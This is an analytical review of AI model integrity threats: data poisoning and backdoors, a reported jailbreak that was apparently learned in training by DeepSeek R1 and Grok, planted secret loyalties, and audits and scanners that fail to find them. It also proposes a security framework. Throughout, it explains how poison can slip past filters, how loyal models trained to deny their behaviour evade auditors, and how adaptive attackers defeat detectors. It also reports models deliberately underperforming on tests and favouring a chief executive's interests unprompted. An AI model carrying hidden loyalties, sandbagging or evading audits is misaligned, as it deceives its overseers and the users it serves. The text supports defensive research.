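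The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest standard model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet both learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the smaller share.

The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned finished models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

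### What the experiment leaves open

The largest model in the main experiment, with 13 billion parameters, was small by current standards. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, 58 times as many. The experiment's result held across a twentyfold range of model sizes and may well hold for larger models, but nobody has published a test at the scale of the K2 Team's model, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

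It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they consider earlier findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but had not planted them during pre-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

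Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than most attackers would want. The experiment on refusals gives some evidence about a more harmful behaviour, but it poisoned fine-tuning data, which an attacker generally needs inside access or a job with a data contractor to do. An outsider poisoning the public web would have to plant the behaviour in pre-training, and the experiment gives little evidence of how many documents that would take.

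The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data. An outsider would first have to get a developer to collect the documents, then get them past the software that removes duplicates and junk. Anthropic thinks the attacker's main problem is access and the exact number of documents matters less. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer.

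Access to training data may not be very difficult, though. Carlini and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Souly and colleagues, estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset, nearly 1,700 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This helps a developer that keeps its training data and has some idea what to search for, but is less useful to one that has no reason to suspect anything.

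### How small the poison is

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or about 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document, which gives about 290,000 tokens and a little over 1 megabyte.

On either figure, the 250 poisoned documents together are less than a millionth the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier theft examples. Even if RAND's cap of 100 gigabytes a year applied to incoming data, they could all arrive within ten minutes, so a developer has to rely on filters instead.

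### A filter that catches 99.9 percent

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, similar to public estimates of the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in total. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many, which is 250,000 documents or about 290 million tokens. The first and last rows of the table extend their calculation.

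| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens | Share of the 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 290,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 290 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Even against the 99.9 percent filter, the poison would make up less than three millionths of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters need to be extraordinarily accurate. A patient attacker with automated tools could probably write 250,000 documents, although getting a developer to collect them all is a separate problem.

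The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. If the number needed rises even slowly with model size, the attacker's task is harder than the table suggests. The calculation also uses the lower estimate of document length. At 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker would need 420 million tokens to get past the 99.9 percent filter.

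A bigger problem is that the calculation treats each document as having an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the filter. Documents written for the same backdoor have a lot in common, so a filter may catch or miss nearly all of them. An attacker might need more than 250,000 documents if the filter recognizes them, but only 250 if it doesn't. An attacker with inside knowledge of the filter can try to write documents it will miss, so keeping the filter secret may matter more than its average accuracy.

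Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never removes clean text. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean text, it would discard a trillion clean tokens to remove fewer than 300 million poisoned ones. Reviewers checking the flagged text would read about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne add that some poisoned data gets past filters even when the defender knows what the attack is meant to do.

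### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1

There is one well-known claim that an outsider has poisoned a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for getting chatbots to ignore their rules, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. They present the case as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening.

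The original account is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny had published jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025, users found that a short request mentioning Pliny by name made R1 drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny say that this worked without a live internet connection, and infer that R1 learned the jailbreaks during training.

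The inference is plausible, since developers routinely train on public code repositories. But the post gives no sign that anyone examined R1's training data or that DeepSeek confirmed the claim. Its "Confirmation" section refers to a social media post by Figueroa himself. The post also doesn't describe the obvious control of sending R1 the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If that had worked too, the explanation might simply be weak safeguards. Both men also had an interest in the story, Pliny because it was his feat and Figueroa because his organization, 0DIN, sells tools for finding such weaknesses.

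A similar episode from around the same time makes the claim about R1 harder to assess. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics by planting text online, which the model found through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classified the trick as indirect prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that a model reads while answering. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model trained on the same repositories. The two can look the same to a user, so the claim depends heavily on whether R1 had no access to the web.

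If the account is right, one person with no access to DeepSeek changed how its model behaved. Pliny published his jailbreaks openly, so the case is weak evidence of how well a covert attempt would work. It is better evidence that developers train on text without checking it closely than that anyone can plant a chosen backdoor in a chosen model.

### A loyalty that auditors did not find

A secret loyalty is harder to plant than a backdoor that produces gibberish, and may be harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to an unnamed real politician in three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

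The three models acquired the loyalty in post-training, from about 60,000 artificial conversations. In new test conversations that met the conditions, they acted on the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. They did so in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the right kind of user and at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician. A cruder version of the 7-billion-parameter model gave similar encouragement in 19 percent of conversations about other politicians. A careless tamperer may therefore leave more evidence for an auditor to find.

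Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking inside them, which is called a black-box audit. They used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue;
- doing the same in a supposedly private space for notes;
- having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format;
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

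The researchers repeated the audit with five levels of knowledge. The table combines results from the five techniques, with 150 answers from each model at each level, and counts only detections that the researchers confirmed by hand.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
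| When the loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty serves, but not when it activates | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditors found nothing until they knew the politician's name. When they knew the name but not the conditions, the most successful technique, direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, worked in only 17 percent of attempts. When they knew both, direct questioning of the 32-billion-parameter model worked in 33 percent. Each technique used only ten handwritten prompts, repeated three times, so a more inventive auditor might have found something even without the name.

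Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios, holds long conversations with a model and scores the results. Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones at the first four levels. With full knowledge, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations, so an auditor without a model for comparison could have wrongly concluded that it had a planted loyalty.

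In principle, an auditor could try every plausible politician, company or state with every plausible condition. With 100 names, 50 conditions and the 20 conversations that Lamerton and Roger used for each test, that would be 100,000 conversations, and somebody or something would have to judge each one. A shorter list of names would reduce that number proportionally. A developer therefore has a practical reason to write down who might want to subvert its models, because auditors could start with those names. A limit on outgoing data doesn't require such a list, since it works the same way whoever the thief is.

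The planted loyalty was fragile, which limits what the experiment shows about how easy a real one would be to find. The behaviour appeared in 70 percent of the researchers' own test conversations but less often in Petri's, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. Some audits may therefore have failed because the model was not very loyal. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker could plant a more dependable loyalty, which would be more dangerous but might also be visible to auditors more often.

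### Reading the training data instead

The poisoned conversations were easier to find than the loyalty they produced. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data that was 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent poison. Total exposure to the poison stayed about the same, and the loyalty appeared at similar rates, in 56 to 65 percent of the test conversations that should have triggered it.

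They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5. They did not tell the model about the loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and they call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence. The numbers are tiny, though. A random sample from the last set would contain only about three poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave its top rating to one of them and to two harmless conversations in every sample. If this false alarm rate held for a set of 60,000 conversations, people would have to review about 1,200 false alarms, which is tedious but possible.

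Such monitoring suits post-training, where the datasets are small enough to read in full. It would be much less useful for finding 250 poisoned documents in pre-training data. At the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, a random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing any poison. A developer would have to run the monitor over the whole corpus, and with trillions of tokens, a 2 percent false-alarm rate would flag far more text than people could read.

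The poisoned conversations were also conspicuous because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A loyalty that only tilted policy advice towards one government would involve blander examples, and a monitor that looks for concerning content might score them a 1.

How much poison an attacker needs also depends on what the model is meant to learn. Lamerton and Roger used the same method to plant a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took the whole set of about 60,000. The figure of 250 documents should therefore not be applied to loyalties. An attacker who wants to plant a loyalty probably has to place far more material, which favours an insider in post-training and gives the developer more to find.

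At one point in training, the simple backdoor also made the model give the planted reply to 21 percent of inputs that did not contain the trigger, and the rate fell to 1 percent only much later. A developer that tested checkpoints throughout training might catch a backdoor while it still misfired often, even if the finished model would pass.

### Audits with more tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had more success with a wider range of hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others included flattering users and inventing citations. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

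An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. This rose to 58.0 percent with the most useful extra tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. These rates are far above those for the narrow loyalty, but ten guesses is generous, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation.

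The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A developer does not know which group a real attacker's model would resemble.

Averages can also overstate the value of trying again. If every attempt on the hardest group had an independent 22 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 92 percent of the time. But the investigator found some behaviours nearly always and others hardly ever. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model, so more attempts with chat would have been mostly wasted. Two of the tools raised the number of successes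 to 15.

In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. This behaviour is quite close to a narrow loyalty, since the model favoured one group and hid it. The investigator rarely discovered the preference by chatting with the model, but succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts once it could make the model write the user's messages, because the model then produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Auditors using the same general technique on Lamerton and Roger's models had found nothing until they knew the politician's name, so success in finding one planted preference does not reliably predict success in finding another.

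Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The second result is relevant to model sabotage, most of which Banerjee and Aarne expect capability tests to reveal fairly easily. That expectation is reasonable when the damage is general, but less so if a model does badly only in certain situations.

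### Looking inside the model

A white-box audit examines a model's weights or internal activity. Developers can do this with their own models, but most outside auditors cannot. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to find even basic backdoors and that white-box methods can often do better. There is good evidence that white-box methods can do better on simple backdoors, but little evidence that they can on planted loyalties.

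Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. Poisoned models partly memorize the examples used to poison them, so the scanner draws a large amount of text from the suspect model, looks for recurring strings, and checks which of them change the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters.

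The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was a theme, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model related to the theme. A different method, based on the model's internal activity, ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor who did not already suspect Harry Potter might have passed over it. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted also depended on a kind of situation rather than a phrase, so a scanner that looks for repeated strings would probably struggle with it. They tested no white-box methods and encourage others to try such methods on their models.

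Another approach is to detect a backdoor as it activates, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes scored above 99 percent AUROC in controlled tests on models with planted backdoors. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour than to a randomly chosen normal one. Some of the probes worked even though they were built without using the trigger.

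A probe can detect a backdoor only when a trigger activates it, so probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for confirming before deployment that it has no backdoor. Triggers would also be rare, so false alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose a probe caught 99 percent of triggered requests and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, and one request in a million contained the trigger. The developer would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

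Finding the internal signs of a backdoor may not let a developer remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They could distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly using the models' internal features. But when they suppressed the features that best detected the trigger, the models usually switched language anyway. A developer in this position could block suspicious requests, but might still have to return to an earlier checkpoint to get a clean model.

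Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools gave limited help to their automated investigator. On the easiest models, the tools raised its average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools, partly because it followed false leads. These results depend on the investigator as well as the tools, and a skilled person might get more out of them. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than real ones, because brief additional training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave recognizable traces.

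Most of these tests also used backdoors that were not designed to evade the detection method being tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests both this case and an attacker who adapts to the method. Its method reads the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model, and it recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against the adaptive attacker, whose backdoors remained just as effective. An insider who can read a developer's detection code, or run it on trial versions of a poisoned model, could adapt in the same way. A developer that relies on such a scanner therefore has to keep it from the people who train the models, much as it would keep a data filter secret from those who supply the data.

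## The proposal for a separate integrity framework

RAND built its security levels around the theft of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found nothing comparable for tampering, so they wrote *AI Integrity* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They know of no framework that maps the threats to a model's integrity, sets levels of protection against them and includes guidance for developers.

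Under the proposal, NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write a single voluntary standard for both confidentiality and integrity, because competing standards would be harder for companies to follow. Only the lists of adversaries and protections would be new. The IAEA takes a similar approach to nuclear sites, using one protection system but ranking targets separately for theft and sabotage.

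### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into model sabotage, which can make a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run, and model subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most sabotage, but a subverted model may score as well as a clean one. In an earlier essay, Banerjee was less sure that developers would recognize sabotage, because an attack can spoil a model's real work without lowering its test scores. Even a developer who sees a drop may not find the cause.

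The form of subversion that least worries Banerjee and Aarne is systematic political bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party on every topic. An evaluator can find such a bias by repeatedly asking political questions. Removing it is harder, because the developer would have to trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

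Backdoors worry them more, since a backdoored model can pass every test until the trigger appears. Their example is an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target.

They worry most about sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model would look for ways to serve its hidden principal in any situation, without a trigger. They think current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may gain both soon. By their definition, the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted falls between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty, because it served one politician but appeared only with certain users.

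An attacker might use the same technique to give a model a backdoor or a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that poisoned data that gives today's models a simple bias could give a more capable model a goal that it schemes to achieve. A developer may therefore need stronger protection for its next model even if its adversaries have not changed.

The proposal leaves out attacks on the training infrastructure, such as bugs that slow down a company's research, although it describes these attacks as quite plausible. The omission is unfortunate because the alleged sabotage at ByteDance was roughly this kind of attack.

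### Who would tamper with a model

The table summarizes the human adversaries in *AI Integrity*. Banerjee and Aarne count executives as insiders, but executives have a separate row here because their position differs from that of other insiders.

| Adversary | Motive | Way in | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited employees, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
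| Employees | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign service | Their own access to training systems and data | Prosecution, civil suits |
| Executives | Personal power, or pressure from others | Authority to override security controls | Weak, since they can influence internal reviews |
| Terrorist groups | A political cause, survival against US forces | Poisoning public data | Military retaliation, prosecution |

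The proposal leaves out criminals who want money, though Banerjee and Aarne considered how they might profit. If hedge funds rely on language models for analysis, an attacker could poison a model to favour certain shares, buy them beforehand and sell after the price rises. But the attacker could not predict how far the model's recommendations would move the market, and regulators watch for unusual trading. Leaving these criminals out seems right for now, but that would need reconsidering if funds let models trade with little supervision.

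Terrorist groups are on the list partly because tampering doesn't require a break-in. A group with little money and modest skills could still post crudely poisoned data where a developer might collect it. Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist groups moderately likely to try but less likely than a state to succeed. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with a model by using the chatbot. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group of users could prompt the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up.

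An executive has little reason to steal weights that the company already owns, so a list of potential thieves can mostly leave out senior leaders. A list of people who might tamper with a model has to include them, because a chief executive with a secretly loyal model could use it to shape policy and public opinion, or send out agents to pursue private interests. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what powerful people do when nobody holds them to account. They also consider junior engineers a risk, since they handle the data and training code directly and attract less attention.

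The proposed standard doesn't fit this list very well. Its three levels copy RAND's upper tiers of attacker: about ten professionals with up to $1 million, about 100 people with up to $10 million, and 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. The lowest level names crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, even though Banerjee and Aarne had dismissed the idea of criminals as tamperers. No level includes executives, who can tell the security team to make an exception, so budget and headcount are poor measures of the threat they pose.

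### Protecting the weights

The main defence against someone who swaps a poisoned model for the real one is a hash, a short code computed from a file. A common type is 32 bytes long whatever the file's size, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The developer signs each checkpoint's hash with a secret key, so an intruder who replaces both the file and its hash still can't forge the signature.

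Before each new training stage, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Servers repeat the comparison regularly while the model is in use, ideally through hardware that an intruder's software can't reach.

The check also catches direct edits to the weights, which may matter more than Banerjee and Aarne expected. They gave such edits low priority because deleting weights leaves obvious zeros and adding random noise makes the model visibly worse. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft researchers have since planted a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it.

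If the poison arrived before anyone approved the file, the developer will sign a poisoned model and then guard it carefully.

Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording each step instead, including the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. An auditor could then check whether the data produced the update.

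Saving a model at every training step would require too much storage. For a 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would require 200 petabytes. Saving them every thousand steps would require a manageable 200 terabytes, and an auditor could rerun the training between two saved points to see whether it gives the same result. But training runs do not normally repeat exactly, so the auditor would have to tell tampering from ordinary variation. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on runs that an outsider could reproduce.

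### Protecting the data and the filters

Collected data doesn't need to change, so it is easier to protect than weights in training. Write-once storage lets people read a file but not edit it. Banerjee and Aarne would add copies in several places, regular hash checks and a rule that several people must approve any change to a dataset. These measures don't remove poison that was already in the data when it arrived.

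Filtering and cleaning create new versions of the data, and the developer would log each transformation. Logging doesn't prevent tampering, but if the developer later discovers poisoned data, investigators can use the log to work out which step let it through.

Developers would also record where each item came from. For a web page, they would record the address and the time of collection, and for machine-written text, the model that wrote it. The model matters because models can pass on traits through text that looks harmless. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a model prompted to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model. A filter would find nothing wrong with the numbers, but a provenance record could show that a suspect model had written them.

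With tamper-proof data, a developer could also run the entire training set through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, since the trigger for a simple backdoor should be somewhere in the data. Banerjee admits that this would be expensive. It would also miss backdoors that a model infers from data that doesn't contain the trigger. In one case, researchers trained a model on the behaviour of the good Terminator from the second film, and it adopted the goals of the murderous one from the first film when told that the year was 1984.

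An attacker may prefer to weaken the filter rather than evade it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest planting samples of known poison in the incoming data. If a filter that normally catches 999 out of 1,000 samples suddenly catches 900, someone should investigate. But a careful attacker could make the filter ignore one kind of poison and still catch the test samples. The method is better at finding crude damage, and it works only if the attacker doesn't know which samples are tests.

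They would also divide knowledge of the filters among teams, so that no insider understands the complete system. They concede that this could make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who do understand all of it.

Several people would have to approve a new model before it goes into service, and someone independent would confirm that it matches the approved checkpoint. A similar check would cover the system prompt. People can bypass a review process, as somebody at xAI did with Grok's prompt, so an approval rule is much stronger if the servers can't load anything without the required signatures.

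If all this fails, a customer can still limit the damage by monitoring the model and giving it narrow tasks. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that the government buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work, since an attacker who has subverted one company's model has probably not subverted them all.

### Costs and recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist many of these measures because they slow people down. They do not estimate how large the slowdown would be, so it is hard to say which controls a developer should adopt first. They doubt that the market will pay for the necessary research and want the US government to help in four ways.

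The proposal's most useful recommendation is probably to run test attacks. Few teams are good at both hacking and machine learning, so the proposal calls for two exercises. In one, intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. In the other, private specialists would start with access to a test system and try to poison a model on it. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose weak military and civilian defences. The results led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

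The programme would begin with one or two volunteers and could become mandatory in its third year for developers with large federal contracts. It would give companies some idea of whether they could catch a tamperer. But Banerjee and Aarne do not know how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, because later training might remove the effect.

Banerjee and Aarne's second recommendation is the voluntary standard. They also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and security agencies exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan had already proposed such a centre, but for critical infrastructure operators that use AI, not the companies that build it. Banerjee and Aarne would include developers and protect them from antitrust claims when they share details of poisoning attacks. Finally, they ask the government's advanced research agencies to hire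 three programme managers to work on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

### How likely the attacks are

*AI Integrity* opens with a story set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal employees' credentials at an AI company, study its filters and fill public code repositories with text that will pass those filters. The company's next coding model then writes subtle security flaws whenever it recognizes American software. Nobody at the company notices for nine months, and by then banks and government agencies have installed the flawed code.

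Banerjee had already questioned this story. A backdoor that reacts to anything American would go off so often that somebody would quite plausibly find it before release. One that reacts to a single obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only software that contains the phrase. Attackers can partly get around this by inserting the phrase into systems they have already broken into, though that limits them to a few targets.

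There is little public evidence of deliberate attacks. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites, apparently for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed what models learn in training. In a preliminary study, 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the researchers mostly blamed a shortage of reliable sources on the topics. There is more convincing evidence that online posts affected the training of xAI's Grok 4, though Banerjee considers this an accident. xAI trained the model on posts from X, which included so many of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks that a short prompt naming Pliny removed the model's restrictions.

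Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is unlikely until AI becomes more important to weapons or the race between the United States and China becomes more urgent. Secret loyalties may also come later. Banerjee argued in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) that a sensible attacker would wait until models can plant loyalties in their successors, because anyone who acts sooner has to repeat the attack on every new model and risks getting caught each time. If so, the apparent absence of secret loyalties so far is weak evidence that the risk will stay low.

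Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and approve major decisions, but an attacker who gained control of such agents would have to deceive few human reviewers.

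In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) is fairly optimistic about defence. The list of those a model might secretly serve is limited, with perhaps 25 names if it covers hostile states, allied governments and company leaders, or up to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. At the 1,000 conversations per name assumed earlier, an auditor would need 25,000 conversations for the short list and 2 million for the long one, and a large developer could automate either. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed even when they knew the right name, so a shorter list reduces the number of conversations needed without making each test reliable.

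Banerjee also expects attackers to use a company's own AI researchers to plant a loyalty, since the job may be too hard for one person. The attackers would have to explain what they wanted, and the company could watch for such requests. Monitoring would help against an employee who has only the company's tools. But a state could plan the attack with its own models, leaving much less for the company to read.

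### Executives and the government

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* rates the risk of secret loyalties as greater from the leaders of AI projects than from foreign adversaries. The danger grows once AI systems replace the employees who might have objected. A chief executive could then tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could do the same to their successors.

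Ordinary security rules offer little protection against this person. Requiring two people to approve a change does little if both can lose their jobs for refusing. An executive may also have the formal right to order a change, so the change may not clearly be unauthorized. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity partly addresses this by covering changes that are secret or unauthorized, but the company's board or the law still has to determine who is entitled to know.

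*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* puts more weight on technical defences. It accepts that governance, markets and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as an instruction in a model's published specification, but argues that secret ones are designed to escape all three. This is a good reason to develop better detection, because a board can't forbid a loyalty it doesn't know about. But it leaves open who should run the detector. An executive could order staff to switch it off or ignore the results, unless the records go to someone outside the executive's control.

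Some favouritism doesn't require tampering. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials that asked them to recommend investments for a fictional company. The models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. A hash check would not detect this, so the remedy has to come from how the organization uses the model.

The government has a similar conflict of interest. All four of Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations rely on executive branch agencies. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, that these agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but no reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors. Developers also depend on the executive branch for defence contracts worth up to $200 million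 each and for export licences covering the chips they train on. A company could therefore bias its model without being ordered to, by guessing what officials would like.

The proposal calls for Congress to create its own evaluator, possibly inside the Government Accountability Office. It argues from incentives and cites no example of an administration asking for a planted loyalty. The closest precedent it offers is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An evaluator under Congress would also answer to politicians, though at least not to those in the administration.

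### How much of the gap is real

Many of the controls in *AI Integrity* are not new. In 2025, Banerjee wrote that most defences against secret loyalties closely match existing work on securing weights and controlling AI systems. For the cybersecurity measures, Banerjee wrote, the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt them. Data filtering and model auditing were exceptions because both still needed a lot of research. Anthropic had earlier called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and noted that large technology companies already used it widely.

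Some of these attacks also fit a category familiar to Microsoft's security staff. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and checkpoints as supply-chain attacks, much as a security team would treat a corrupted software library. The SL5 draft also covers integrity, but it assumes a single main human adversary.

The gap is therefore narrower than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Developers know how to sign files, keep logs and require approvals, but they lack an agreed description of who might tamper with a model and dependable ways to find what those people plant. A standards body could write the description fairly soon, but requiring detection methods would not make them work.

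Some of the controls are already in use or close to it, although nothing indicates that *AI Integrity* prompted them. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. The company wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

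Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This goes further than hashing a stored file, which cannot prove that the file produced the answers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was thinking of very sophisticated attackers who might alter a model after training to sabotage its work or make it serve them. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signing has caught one harmless fault. Like a hash, the prototype would not detect that a model had been poisoned during training.

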